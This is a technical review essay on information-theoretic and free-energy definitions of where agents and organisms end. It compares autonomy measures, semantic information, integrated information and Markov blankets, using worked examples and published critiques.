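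In *Autonomy*, Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008) proposed measuring a system's autonomy by the information its present state carries about its next state, given the history of the environment. Conditioning on that history excludes whatever the environment could have determined. They say this works well when the system cannot influence the environment at all. For the opposite extreme, a system with full control over its environment, an earlier working paper by Ay, Bertschinger and colleagues recommends leaving the environment out, so that autonomy becomes I(S′; S), the mutual information between the system's next and present states.

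A woman's shadow predicts where she will stand next about as well as her own current state does, so conditioning on the shadow gives her an autonomy score near zero, even though she controls the shadow. The same low score would be correct for a puppet conditioned on the hand that moves it. The probabilities can be alike in the two cases, so one has to know which controls the other before choosing the formula.

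Krakauer and colleagues also prove that a closed system is *sufficient*, meaning that once its present state is known, its past doesn't help predict its future. The converse fails for the sealed sensor-and-lamp device. It is sufficient, because its earlier states don't help predict the next weather, but it isn't closed, because it keeps receiving new information from the weather. Otto without his notebook isn't sufficient. He writes down the museum's address on Monday, has forgotten it by Thursday, and on Friday reads it and goes. His state on Monday therefore helps predict his state on Friday, even when his state on Thursday is known. Counting the notebook as part of S removes Monday's extra predictive value, which is some support for Clark and Chalmers. The test isn't perfect, though, because a steady east wind would also make a forgetful sailor's past informative about where he will drift,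 and the wind isn't part of the sailor.

### Organisms, colonies and whirlpools

Krakauer and colleagues build a theory of individuals on these quantities. An individual, for them, is an aggregate that carries information from its past into its future, and they distinguish three forms:

- *organismal individuality*, A* = I(S′; S)
- *colonial individuality*, A = I(S′; S | E)
- *environmentally determined individuality*, nC = I(S′; E | S), where nC stands for non-closure.

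The 2020 journal version explains the three by dividing the total information about S′ into four parts. Some of it comes only from the system, some comes only from the environment, some is *shared*, so that either could supply it, and some is *complementary*, so that neither supplies it without the other. Then

A* = system only + shared

A = system only + complementary

nC = environment only + complementary.

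Krakauer and colleagues interpret an organism as combining private information with a good deal of information that it shares with its surroundings through adaptation or learning. An aggregation of microbes shares little information with its surroundings in advance and regulates itself through constant interaction. A vortex in a fluid exists because temperature differences drive it. Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge several rival ways to calculate the four parts, but the choice doesn't affect A*, A or nC, which are all ordinary information quantities.

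Their worked example has two units, each with the value +1 or −1, one playing the system and the other the environment. The system's next state can depend on its own state, on the environment's state, or on the two in combination. The table shows each measure's value, in bits, when one of these influences is strong enough to determine the system's next state. A "random" environment is set by a fresh coin flip at every step. A "slow" one keeps its state 98% of the time, a setting they also use.

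| Next state of the system | Environment | A* | A | nC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as its present state | random | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Copy of the environment | random | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Copy of the environment | slow | 0.87 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Whether system and environment match | random | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The third row shows a problem with using A* to look for organisms. The unit only copies its surroundings, as a thermometer does, and it scores 0.87 bits of organismal individuality because its surroundings rarely change. Krakauer and colleagues describe this region of their results as adaptation, in which the system has internalised the flow from the environment. That description fits an animal whose instincts match the seasons, but A* gives the thermometer the same score. The colonial measure A correctly gives the thermometer zero, but it would also give nearly zero to the woman with the shadow.

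They call the difference A* − A *non-trivial informational closure*. It equals I(S′; E) − I(S′; E | S), so it is large when a system has a lot of information about its environment but receives little that is new. This distinguishes a well-informed closed system from a stone in a sealed box. The 2014 version predicts that the difference will be high for communities that interact with their surroundings in complex, synergistic ways. That can't be right, because synergy adds to A but not to A*, so it lowers the difference, which is −1 in the last row of the table. The journal version associates such communities with A instead.

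All these quantities are measured in bits, so individuality comes in degrees. To use an example from the 2014 paper, one would expect a blood cell to have more of it than a neuron. Individuals can also be nested, because each choice of S gets its own calculation. A cell can score well when the rest of the body counts as its environment, and the body can score well when the cell is part of the system. Likewise, an ant and its colony can both count as individuals. There is some evidence that degrees of closure matter in living things. *Community First Theory* describes communities of genetically identical cells of *Tetrahymena*, a single-celled organism, in which some cells were coupled to others and some were informationally closed or independent. The kind of division in a community measurably affected how faithfully ways of moving passed from one generation to the next.

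### The inflow does not distinguish a sensor from a leak

In the sensor-and-lamp example, let S be the whole device, (V, A, P), and let E be the weather and the lamp. The sensor's next reading copies the present weather, a coin flip that nothing in the device predicts, so E adds 1 bit of information about S′. E can't add more, because the lamp doesn't affect the device and the weather holds only 1 bit. The inflow I(S′; E | S) is therefore 1 bit whatever q is.

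Critch's infiltration does change with q, and the chain rule shows how the two are related:

I(S′; E | S) = I((V′, A′); E | S) + I(P′; E | S, V′, A′).

The first term on the right is the infiltration, and the second is the information the sensor adds to what has already leaked. At q = 0.5, they are 0.31 and 0.69 bits. A busier wire raises the first term and lowers the second by the same amount, so their sum, the inflow, stays the same. For any system, the inflow is an upper limit on the infiltration, but it doesn't show how much of the information came through the sensor.

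The wire does reduce autonomy. A* falls from 2 bits for the sealed device to 1 bit at q = 1, because the memory and the sensor then hold the same bit and the device carries less of its past forward. But replacing the memory with a second, legitimate sensor would have the same effect. At q = 1 the memory has the same dynamics as a second sensor, and a description in terms of S and E cannot include the fact that someone intended it to be a memory.

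Requiring a small inflow would not help either, because an agent has to perceive. Krakauer and colleagues say that a system with minimal inflow (nC) is completely insensitive to its environment and not adaptive in any real sense.

They also suggest using the measures to search for a boundary. Start with some candidate S, move a further part of the world, D, into it, and see whether autonomy rises and the inflow falls. If R is the environment that remains,

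new inflow = old inflow − I(S′; D | S) + I(D′; R | D, S, S′).

The middle term is the flow from D to S, which is now internal. The last term is the flow from the rest of the world into D, which now counts as inflow. According to the 2014 paper, if autonomy rises and the inflow falls, there are grounds for believing that the larger system captures more of the individual.

This rule fails badly on the sealed device. The device alone has A* = 2 bits and an inflow of 1 bit. Adding the weather raises A* to 3 bits and cuts the inflow to 0, so the rule counts the weather as part of the device. Adding the lamp raises A* to 4 bits, and the system is now the whole world. Krakauer and colleagues concede that, in general, neither A* nor A fixes a precise boundary, because both can only grow or stay the same as the system gets larger. One would have to add a penalty for size.

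A fixed penalty per variable doesn't solve the problem in this example. Each variable added along the chain from weather to lamp contributes exactly 1 bit, so the system expands to include everything if the penalty is below 1 bit and shrinks to nothing if it is above 1 bit. It seems fair to say that the sealed device is just a delay line, with no boundary more natural than any other. But then the boundary around (V, A, P) came from the person who described the device, and this is also true in Critch's account of it.

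A size correction also matters for applications. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* interprets the theory as saying that an individual predicts its own future better than any of its parts, and that any addition makes the prediction worse. With plain A* as the score, the second condition can never hold. The number of candidates matters too. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* points out that n variables allow 2ⁿ − 2 ways to choose a system and an environment. With twenty variables, that is more than a million.

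### Scrambling what a system knows

None of these measures depends on whether the information helps the system. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) focus on this question in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*. They define *semantic information* as the information a system has about its environment that is causally necessary for the system to continue existing. To find it, they imagine breaking the correlations between system and environment, then compare how well the system persists afterward with how well it persists with the correlations intact.

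If we swap rocks between fields, a year later they are no more likely to have crumbled into dust than if we had left them alone. If we move a hurricane to another stretch of warm ocean under cool air, an hour later it will be in much the same condition as before. But if we move birds that have hidden food for the year to random places in the forest, they can't find their stores, and more of them die. The hurricane shows that a system can need a constant supply of energy to keep going but hardly any information.

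The formal version starts from the joint probabilities p(s, e) of the system's and the environment's initial states. A full scramble replaces them with p(s)p(e), which keeps the same systems and environments but pairs them at random. The dynamics then run unchanged for a chosen time τ. Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure the system's *viability* at the end as its negative entropy, and the value of the information is the loss of viability due to scrambling. They chose entropy partly because living states are rare. By one estimate, the possible arrangements of the atoms in an *E. coli* bacterium outnumber the living ones by a factor of about 2 to the power 46 million, so a bacterium whose state is very uncertain is almost certainly dead.

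A full scramble shows whether the information matters, but not which part of it. So they also consider partial scrambles, which merge some of the environment's states into groups and keep only the system's information about which group the environment is in. The semantic information is the fewest bits a partial scramble can leave while keeping viability at its original level.

Their main example is an agent looking for food that is equally likely to be in any of five locations in a row. The agent starts in the middle, at location 3, and knows exactly where the food is, which amounts to log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits of information. At each step it moves towards the food, and it eats if the food is within one location. If it goes too long without eating, it enters a high-entropy "death" state, and its chance of leaving that state is around 10⁻³⁴.

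If the food is at 2, 3 or 4, the agent can eat at once, so it doesn't matter which. Merging these three locations doesn't reduce viability after five steps, but merging location 1 or 5 with any other would. The agent therefore has to know only which of three groups contains the food. The groups have probabilities 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, so this takes 1.37 bits. About 60% of the agent's information is meaningful in this sense, and the remaining 0.95 bits are idle.

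Scrambling all the information lowers the agent's viability by 22.1 bits. Acquiring a bit takes a minimum amount of work, which could instead have lowered the agent's entropy by one bit. By this measure, the benefit of the information is 22.1/2.32, or about 9.5 times the benefit of using that minimum work directly. The ratio can be far larger in other cases. For example, if a system uses a single bit to find which of two places holds a hamburger with a million joules of energy, the ratio at room temperature is something like 10²⁶. The value of information can also be negative, as in a variant where the agent walks away from the food.

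This version concerns what the agent knows at the start. To cover what it learns later, Kolchinsky and Wolpert scramble the *transfer entropy* from environment to system at each step, which is I(S′; E | S), the same inflow as before. For the sensor-and-lamp device, this means feeding it coin flips unrelated to the weather. Its readings were already coin flips, so its entropy doesn't change. The inflow therefore has no value for any q, which seems right, since the device has nothing to gain or lose.

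But the method doesn't separate leaks from perceptions either. Suppose the woman behind the thin wall gets supper only if she calls the coin toss correctly. What she hears through the wall then helps keep her alive, just as the photograph does. And she might receive any amount of useless information through the slot.

The choice of viability function is also open to objection, as Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge. The scientist, not the system, chooses it. Low entropy doesn't guarantee that a thing has stayed alive or remained the same thing, since a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy. An animal that reliably froze solid would score very well by this measure. Kolchinsky and Wolpert reply that a good viability function at least applies to any physical system, whereas utility functions usually fit particular situations, and that nearly any goal requires continued existence.

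The definition takes the division into S and E as given. Kolchinsky and Wolpert propose choosing the division, timescale and starting probabilities that maximise semantic information, and they suggest that this could identify agents automatically. *Hybrid Life* (Baltieri, Iizuka and colleagues, 2022) describes the underlying conjecture that autonomous agents will generally have a lot of semantic information, both stored and newly observed. This search has an advantage over the one with A*, because it can't end up choosing the whole world as S. There would then be no environment to have information about, and the score would be zero. This doesn't settle whether the division with the best score falls at the edge of anything we would call an agent.

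### Cutting a system at its weakest point

Another way to intervene is to damage the system itself. *Integrated information theory*, which began as a theory of consciousness, cuts a set of elements in two and replaces the signals crossing the cut with noise. The *integrated information*, φ, is how much this changes the set's behaviour when the cut is chosen to change it least. If φ is above zero, the set is in some sense a whole. The theory draws the boundary around the set with the highest φ.

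The full calculation is feasible only for very small systems. Aguilera and Di Paolo (2018), in *Integrated information in the thermodynamic limit*, simplified the measure and applied it to a model with infinitely many units, each of which is up or down and tends to follow the average of the units that influence it. One region, the agent, influences itself with strength r. The other region, the environment, doesn't influence itself at all. The two influence each other with strength c. If a and e are the regions' averages, then

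a′ = tanh(½(r·a + c·e)) and e′ = tanh(c·a).

When r + c² is below 2, both averages settle at zero. Above 2, they settle at one of two non-zero values. Just above this critical point, the integrated information of the agent alone and that of the agent and environment together both grow without limit. The agent's value is proportional to r and the joint value to c², with the same factor multiplying both. This is because the least disruptive cut of the agent removes one of its links to itself, while the least disruptive cut of the whole removes a link between the agent and the environment.

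So we only need to compare r with c² at the critical point. For c = 0.8, r is 1.36 and c² is 0.64, so the agent is the more integrated unit. For c = 1.2, r is 0.56 and c² is 1.44, so the agent together with its environment is the more integrated unit. By these formulas, the switch happens at c = 1.

If the influence differs in the two directions, the product of the two strengths replaces c². This answers the objection about the sailor better than reliable coupling did. Otto writes in his notebook and later reads it, so both strengths are substantial, and on this measure the notebook could become part of him. The sea throws the sailor about, but he barely affects it, so the product is tiny however rough the weather, and the sea could not become part of him.

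Aguilera and Di Paolo had to change the theory to get their result. The standard version treats everything outside the set as random noise, which makes critical points appear where there are none in very large systems, so they let the outside operate normally. In *Integrated Information and Autonomy in the Thermodynamic Limit* (2018), they split the agent into a sensor region and a motor region and gave the environment some dynamics of its own. The same switch occurs, but the agent stays dominant over a slightly wider range. The paper also criticises Bertschinger and colleagues' approach because correlations don't show what the system contributed and what the environment did. The woman and her shadow are an example of this.

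Aguilera, Alquézar and Bedia, in *Agency and Integrated Information in a Minimal Sensorimotor Model*, applied the standard theory to a system of three units: a sensor, a motor and an environment. When feedback from motor to sensor is weak, the most integrated group of units is the whole loop. When it is strong, the group is only the sensor and motor. At a feedback strength of around 1.1, the group changes from moment to moment with the state of the system. They propose to define agency as the capacity to extend and contract one's boundary in this way. This is an attractive way to describe tool use, though it makes it hard to say who is extending the boundary.

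These models are highly idealised, and the researchers decided beforehand which units would represent the agent. They then used the calculation to choose between a couple of candidates.

### Patterns instead of systems

In *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, Biehl (2018) objects to starting with a candidate system. Work on closure, autonomy and individuality represents the agent by a variable or set of variables that exists at every moment in every possible history. But a dish may contain a worm in one history and none in another, while the variables describing the dish exist in both. Searching over all possible sets of variables doesn't meet the objection, because the search still selects the same set for every history.

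Biehl sets three conditions for a general definition of an *entity*, the wider class to which agents belong. An entity must be able to extend over space and time. It must be able to occupy different parts of the world at different times, as a moving animal does. And it must be able to vary between histories in its state, in which parts of the world it occupies, and in whether it exists at all. A fixed set of variables can meet the first two conditions if it includes different variables for different times, but it can't meet the third.

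He therefore defines entities as *spatiotemporal patterns*. A pattern consists of particular variables at particular times together with the values they actually take, such as these cells being on now and those cells being on a moment later. To decide which patterns are entities, cut a pattern x into parts x₁, …, xₖ and calculate

log₂ [p(x) / (p(x₁) × … × p(xₖ))].

This is positive if the parts occur together more often than they would by chance. Biehl defines a pattern's *complete local integration* as the lowest value across all the ways of dividing it into parts. If that value is positive, the pattern is an entity, and every part of it makes the rest more probable. For example, the front half of a cat is good evidence for the back half, because half a cat is much rarer than a whole one.

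Like integrated information, this approach involves finding the weakest cut, but it evaluates the pattern that actually occurred and treats time the same way as space. Because a pattern that extends through time already includes its continuation, this avoids a problem with methods that identify objects one moment at a time. When two moving patterns collide and one emerges, those methods don't determine which survived, if either did.

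Biehl's simplest example has two coins that never change and don't affect each other, observed at three moments. Suppose the first coin shows heads throughout. That pattern has probability 1/2, while the probabilities of any two parts it is split into multiply to 1/4, so the lowest result is log₂ 2 = 1 bit and the coin's history is an entity. Both coins together are not an entity, because separating one coin from the other gives log₂ 1 = 0. This agrees with common sense, but the first coin at only the first and third moments also scores 1 bit, so it counts as an entity too. A criterion that worked this way for worms would count a worm from Monday to Wednesday as one entity and the same worm on only Monday and Wednesday as another.

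Biehl found that a single history can contain entities that share a past and then differ. This complicates his definition of perception, which classifies the environments an entity might meet by the futures they make probable for it. When several entities share a past, the classification depends on an arbitrary choice among them. The calculation is also very demanding, since even ten variables can be divided into parts in 115,975 ways, and Biehl says it is infeasible for large systems without significant approximations. He also doesn't claim that every entity is an agent. A soap bubble passes the test for an entity, but an agent must also act, perceive and pursue goals, and his thesis doesn't define what pursuing goals means.

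## Do Markov blankets mark the real edges of living things?

Biehl distinguishes being an entity from perceiving, while Karl Friston links the two much more closely. Friston's *free energy principle* holds that any system that persists behind a Markov blanket will look as if it is inferring what lies on the other side. Friston and his followers have applied the principle to cells, brains, societies and the Earth's climate, and *How do inner screens enable imaginative experience?* extends it to anything that physically exists.

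### From persisting to inferring

Friston divides the world into internal, active, sensory and external states, which correspond to V, A, P and E. He rules out the same four arrows between inside and outside as Critch. He adds the condition that, at any one moment, V and E must be independent given A and P.

Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2021), in *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle*, begin the argument with persistence. They treat a persisting thing as one in a *steady state*, meaning that the probability of finding it in each possible condition stays the same over time. Random disturbances keep pushing it towards improbable conditions, so its own motion must on average carry it back. If p(x) is the steady-state probability of state x, the *surprisal* of x is −log p(x), which is high for improbable states, and

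average motion = (Q − Γ) × slope of the surprisal.

The surprisal is like the inside of a bowl, and the system is like a marble in it that keeps getting jogged. Γ, the strength of the disturbances, determines how fast the marble rolls back down. Q describes the *solenoidal flow*, in which the marble circles the bowl at a constant height. Breathing and other bodily rhythms are examples of this circling.

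The blanket is what allows them to describe this motion as inference. For each state of the boundary, there is an average internal state and also a probability distribution over what is outside. If we pair them up, the average internal state works like a pointer on a dial, with each position standing for a belief q about the outside. The *variational free energy* is

F = −log p(V, A, P) + D(q‖p(E | A, P)),

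which is the surprisal plus the KL divergence of the belief from the correct one. If the second term stays roughly constant, a system that rolls downhill in surprisal also rolls downhill in F. Statisticians reduce F deliberately when they want to approximate a Bayesian calculation that is too hard to do exactly. So Friston and colleagues say that one can interpret the system as doing the same.

A mercury thermometer has a Markov blanket. The air temperature is the external state, the temperature of the mercury in the bulb is the sensory state, the volume of the mercury is the active state, and the height of the column is the internal state. The blanket condition holds because once you know the volume, knowing the air temperature doesn't help you predict the height. Each height corresponds to a range of likely air temperatures, so one can describe the thermometer either as responding to heat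 or as inferring the temperature. A thing can therefore infer in this sense without being alive.

Friston and colleagues define a thing as something that has a blanket, and nothing in the argument so far derives the blanket from the fact that the thing persists. They then ask what kind of motion would produce a blanket. Their main requirement is *sparse coupling*, which means that no state is directly influenced by all the others. In 2013 Friston had expected short-range forces to be enough to produce a blanket, since distant things can then affect each other only through what lies between them.

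The steady state is also a large assumption, because animals grow and age and reach a permanent state only when they die. According to *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization* (Possati, 2025), newer versions of the principle don't assume a steady state. They choose the probabilities that assume the least, with the boundaries added as constraints. This removes a doubtful assumption, but the theorist then has to put the boundary in at the start.

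### How a memory breaks the blanket

Independence at a single moment sounds much like the absence of direct influence, but the two can come apart. Suppose we alter the sensor-and-lamp device so that its memory keeps the first day's weather for ever and its switch flips at random. Somebody outside also wrote the first day's weather in a ledger. The sensor has long since moved on to later weather, so neither it nor the switch gives any information about the first day. But the memory and the ledger still agree, and therefore

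I(V; E | A, P) = 1 bit.

The infiltration is 0, because the memory's next state depends only on its present one, and nothing predicts the switch. The exfiltration is also 0, because the memory doesn't affect anything else. The shared bit came in through the sensor on the first day, which is the proper channel. The device therefore has a perfect boundary by Critch's measure, but A and P are not a blanket by Friston's condition.

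The example also works with a memory that changes, which matters because a defender could object that a permanent memory has no single steady state, since its long-run behavior depends on how it started. Suppose that at each step, with probability ε, somebody replaces the ledger entry with the result of a new coin toss. The sensor shows the new entry one step later, and the memory copies it one step after that. At all other times the sensor is blank. The memory can be out of date only between a replacement and the copying of the new entry, and the inside and outside share (1 − ε)² bits given the boundary. For ε = 0.01, this is 0.98 bits, and both leaks are still 0.

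Inga is in the same position as this device whenever she remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street without looking at it. If A and P form a blanket at a given moment, then

I(V; E) ≤ I((A, P); E),

so the inside can't hold more information about the outside than the senses and actions show at that instant. A memory is useful precisely because it holds more than that. Any animal that knows a lasting fact about its surroundings will therefore tend to violate the condition when the fact is out of sight.

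The device described earlier, whose stray wire always acts, shows the opposite failure. It has a perfect blanket at every moment, but its sensor does nothing.

One remedy is to include the boundary's past in the blanket. If all four forbidden arrows are absent, the inside and outside started out independent, and no random event affects both at once, then V and E are independent given the whole history of A and P, because anything they have in common must have passed through the boundary at some time. For example, a complete record of the sensor would include the first day's weather, so the ledger would add nothing to it. However, a blanket made of histories isn't a physical surface on an animal's body.

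### Counterexamples and replies

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, proved that neither condition implies the other, even in very simple systems with a proper steady state. Their counterexample has one variable each for the outside, the senses, the actions and the inside. Each variable drifts back towards zero, receives random noise, and pushes the variables it is allowed to influence. The inside and outside have no direct influence on each other, but with the senses and actions held fixed, they still have a correlation of 0.15, or about 0.017 bits of shared information. This dependence is small, but it means the system has no Markov blanket despite the separation. In another example, all four forbidden influences are weakly present and exactly cancel the leftover dependence, so there is a blanket without the separation.

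Friston and colleagues agree that neither condition implies the other, but reply that the principle only ever applied to systems that satisfy both, and that early papers failed to make this explicit. They then describe a form of motion that guarantees both conditions. It also requires the actions to be independent of the outside and the senses to be independent of the inside, in each case given all the other states. This reply keeps the mathematics valid by narrowing the claim. Anyone applying the principle to a bacterium now has to show that the bacterium meets these conditions, and its survival alone is not enough evidence.

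The dispute is also about whether the inside infers anything. Biehl and colleagues showed that the belief q can be arbitrarily far from the correct one, even when the equations of the original argument hold. Friston and colleagues answer that the gap doesn't matter if it is about the same size everywhere, since raising a whole hillside by ten metres doesn't change its slopes. They acknowledge that nothing guarantees the gap will be this uniform.

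Friston and colleagues also say that the critics overlooked which states carry the beliefs. They assign the beliefs to the average internal state for a given state of the boundary, and say the interpretation as inference holds only on average. But Biehl and colleagues had already pointed out that this average depends only on A and P, so it can't contain anything about the outside that A and P don't. In the ledger example, the average memory given a blank sensor is halfway between sun and rain, whatever is written in the ledger. Friston and colleagues compare the averaging to the standard neuroscience practice of averaging a brain's responses over many trials. That is a good way to measure a faint response, but Inga has to find the museum using what she actually remembers today, not an average of what she might have remembered.

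In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) examined how often the required conditions hold. They studied linear systems with random noise and weak influences between the parts, which are about the simplest systems that can perceive and act. Even in these systems, the blanket and the required restrictions on solenoidal flow occurred together only within a very narrow range of settings. The systems that met both conditions also lacked the asymmetry between perceiving and acting expected in living things.

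Aguilera and colleagues attribute this to the loop between perception and action. Pearl could read a variable's blanket off the arrows because his diagrams had no loops. In a loop, effects return to where they started, and over time they create correlations that extend past the boundary. The researchers expect stronger or nonlinear influences to make the problem worse, though their calculations don't cover those cases.

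They also object to the averaging, by analogy with evolution. The members of a population may, on average, do whatever maximises the number of genes passed on, but this average is little help in predicting what a particular animal will do next, because that depends on the animal's own history. Similarly, averaging over everything that could have led to the boundary's present state discards the history that made this system behave as it does.

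Several of Friston's collaborators replied. *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets* (2022), by Conor Heins and Lancelot Da Costa, works out when sparse coupling produces a blanket in systems with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) steady state. In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima* (2022), Ramstead and Sakthivadivel discuss an ambiguity in how earlier papers described the motion of a system's most likely state, and argue that Aguilera and colleagues misinterpreted the relation between surprisal and free energy. Neither point affects how rare the blankets turned out to be.

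### A test on chemical spots

Linear equations are a poor model of an organism, so a test on something more lifelike is useful. In *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, Pearson (2026) simulated two chemicals that diffuse across a surface, one of which feeds on the other. With suitable settings, the feeding chemical gathers into round spots that grow, divide, compete for food and die. The spots influence each other only through diffusion, so the simulation is a good place to look for the blankets that Friston expected short-range forces to produce.

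Pearson measured the concentration of the feeding chemical in the core of each spot and in a ring just outside it, using about 96,000 observations of spots. The two concentrations shared 0.11 bits of information. When he conditioned on the flow of both chemicals across the spot's edge, which seems a natural choice for the state of the boundary, the shared information rose to 0.19 bits.

The flow depends on the difference between the concentrations on the two sides, so once you know the flow, either concentration helps you work out the other. In the same way, if a card shows whether two coins match, you can work out one coin from the other. When Pearson conditioned on the concentrations at the edge itself, the shared information fell, but only to 0.09 bits.

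A much thicker boundary worked. When Pearson conditioned on the flow and on a few averages over a band of surrounding fluid about as wide as a spot's radius, the core shared less than 0.01 bits with the region beyond. But disks of the same size in places without a spot also passed the test, and they needed a band only two-thirds as thick. The only sign of the spot was that its influence reached slightly further. Any patch of the fluid would therefore have a blanket, so finding one around a spot doesn't show that the spot is a special kind of thing.

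The test is limited because Pearson used single averages to represent each region and compared the two sides at one instant, although he notes that a blanket may more naturally concern history. A richer description of the boundary or a record of its past might do better than the flow did.

Pearson also calculated a variational free energy for the spots. It rose before each division and fell afterwards, as he had hoped. But over the life cycle it had a correlation of 0.93 with a much simpler quantity, the difference between a spot's profile and the average profile. Pearson doesn't count the pattern as evidence of inference, because one can calculate the free energy in the same way whether or not a spot is inferring anything.

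### The map and the territory

Pearson's empty disks illustrate an objection that philosophers had already made on more general grounds. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, by Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, gives separate names to Pearl's concept and Friston's. A *Pearl blanket* belongs to a statistical model and shows which variables the model's user can ignore. A *Friston blanket* is supposed to be a physical border between an organism and its world. Bruineberg and colleagues accuse Friston's followers of treating a feature of the model as a feature of the world it describes.

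Their main example is Friston's 2013 simulation of a "primordial soup", in which particles drift through a fluid and affect their neighbours through mechanical and electrochemical forces. Friston made a table of which particles affected which, picked out the eight most densely connected ones, and called them internal. He then used Pearl's rule to find their blanket. In a picture of the soup, the blanket particles surround the internal ones like a cell membrane.

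Bruineberg and colleagues reply that this is hardly surprising when forces act only at short range. They also point out that Friston chose the number eight himself, and that he included electrochemical forces in his table but left out mechanical ones without giving a reason. Other choices could have put the membrane somewhere else.

The rule can also give strange answers, as in the knee-jerk reflex. When a doctor taps a patient's knee with a hammer, the tap activates neurons in the spinal cord, which make the leg kick. The patient's brain can activate the same neurons. If we choose the brain's command as the internal state, its blanket must contain the neurons, which are its effect, and the hammer, which is another cause of that effect. The doctor's hammer then becomes part of the patient's boundary. If we choose the spinal neurons as the internal state instead, the blanket includes the kick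 and anything else that might move the leg, such as another person's foot.

The hammer is in the blanket for the same reason as the third coin in the bell example. It helps one work out the brain's command, but that doesn't make it part of the patient.

Bruineberg and colleagues give Friston's followers two options. They can use blankets as a modelling tool, which is harmless but reveals little about where organisms end, or they can claim that blankets are real borders. The second option requires further premises about the world, and the case for it will rest mostly on those premises. This seems right, but it doesn't show that no suitable premises exist. Critch's definition could be seen as an attempt to supply some, since it adds conditions on influence and on the system's decisions.

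The journal also published 35 commentaries on the paper. One commentator argued that a general theory of agents need not deliver a single boundary, and that extra assumptions need not be arbitrary or make the boundary any less real. This argument has some merit. A surgeon may treat a driver as ending at the skin, while the driver, when parking, does better to count the bumper as part of himself. Both boundaries correspond to real facts about what affects what. But accepting this argument means giving up the idea that mathematics alone could settle where an organism ends. Bruineberg and colleagues quote supporters of Friston who say they let biological systems carve out their own boundaries, but who later in the same paper place a blanket around the whole human species.

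Another group of commentators preferred to put the blanket inside the agent's own model, as part of how an animal represents the difference between itself and the world. To learn what its actions cause, an animal has to treat them as coming from outside the part of the world it is learning about. Rats appear to do this, because they distinguish a light that signals food from a light they turned on themselves by pressing a button. This view may be a good account of how rats learn, but it doesn't explain the edges of bacteria, which have no such model as far as we know.

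Some later work, such as *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026), separates the mathematical meaning of "Markov blanket" from Friston's physical interpretation. The paper treats the wall, rim and handle of a cup as the cup's Markov blanket. Since a cup isn't alive, the example also shows that having a blanket has little to do with being alive.

### Causal, weak and graded blankets

Since the momentary blanket fails for things with memories, one repair is to define the boundary by what affects the future. In 2020 Fernando Rosas and colleagues proposed *causal blankets*, which do this without requiring a steady state. They apply to any two processes that run side by side, such as a device and its surroundings. The sensory part is the information in the surroundings' past that helps to predict the device's next step, given the device's own past. Swapping the device and its surroundings in this definition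 gives the active part.

This handles the changing ledger well. Most of the time, nothing in the surroundings helps to predict the device, even though the ledger and the memory agree. Only a new entry that is about to reach the sensor helps, so the sensory part consists only of such entries. The active part is the switch setting, which determines the lamp's state.

However, Rosas and colleagues also proved that every pair of processes has a causal blanket. We could group the device's memory with the lamp, treat everything else as the surroundings, and still get a causal blanket. So causal blankets are a good way to describe the interaction across a boundary that someone has already drawn, but the existence of one is no reason to draw the boundary there. Pairs differ in how well the description in terms of perception and action works, which depends on a form of integrated information.

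Another way to repair the idea is to accept that blankets are imperfect but argue that they become nearly perfect in large systems. Possati summarises a result by Dalton Sakthivadivel, who used a "blanket index" to measure the strength of the couplings between inside and outside. If these couplings are independent random numbers within fixed limits, almost all of them vanish as the number of variables grows without bound. Sakthivadivel called the result a *weak* Markov blanket. This looks promising for organisms, which contain an enormous number of variables.

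But many tiny dependences can add up. Suppose there are a thousand variables inside and a thousand outside, all Gaussian, with no correlations within either group. If every inside variable has a correlation of 0.0008 with every outside variable, the dependence between any single pair is too small to notice. Together, the two sides share 0.74 bits of mutual information, and the total stays the same if we increase the number of variables and shrink each correlation in proportion. Evolution has also tuned many of an organism's couplings together, so they aren't independent random numbers. An eye, for example, responds to just those features of the world that matter to the animal.

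Possati proposes replacing the sharp edge with *blanket density*, which assigns every point in space a number between 0, where inside and outside are fully coupled, and 1, where they are fully separate. He suggests that agents generally move towards regions of lower density, where they can learn more about their surroundings. His framework also includes cases where agents do the opposite, and a hedgehog rolling into a ball might be an example.

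A graded boundary is more realistic than a sharp one for things like the scent around an animal or the soil around a root. It also fits the idea of a soft boundary, except that the softness now varies from place to place. But the density depends on the observer and the scale of observation, as Possati himself says. A point on the surface of a liver cell is on the boundary if we are studying the cell, but well inside the boundary if we are studying the person.

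### Blankets inside blankets

Friston's supporters see this dependence on scale as a strength. In *The Markov blankets of life*, Kirchhoff and colleagues describe organisms as blankets made of blankets, with cells inside organs inside bodies. They also distinguish "mere" active inference, which a blanket makes possible in almost any system, from an adaptive kind, and say that only the adaptive kind makes a system autonomous. So even on this account, a blanket alone doesn't mark out a living thing.

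*Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) proposes conditions under which blankets can nest, so that a group of interacting agents, each with its own blanket, also has a collective one. The agents interact through their boundaries, and different parts of those boundaries play different roles for the group. The raider ants are a rough example. When two ants touch antennae, the contact is part of both ants' boundaries, so the boundaries overlap. For the colony, that contact is an internal event, while an ant's feet on the warming floor are part of the colony's senses.

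If boundaries can nest and overlap like this, we can't use blankets to tell which boundaries belong to agents. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) suggests that social groups and colonies might have their own blankets, but it says that other processes make an organism's boundary, such as self-production and maintaining the conditions the organism needs to survive. The blanket describes the resulting boundary statistically.

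López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, go further and treat blankets as modelling tools that come after a theory of agency. They note that steady-state probabilities may describe pendulums, power grids, candles and organisms alike. They think the important test is whether a system rebuilds the structures that keep it going, and whether it would fall apart if it stopped. A cell makes its own membrane, whereas a cup depends on somebody else to make and mend it. This test is close to Critch's clause (d), and probabilities alone can't settle whether a system meets either one. They therefore want evidence from interventions, such as disabling the process thought to maintain the boundary and seeing whether the boundary fails.

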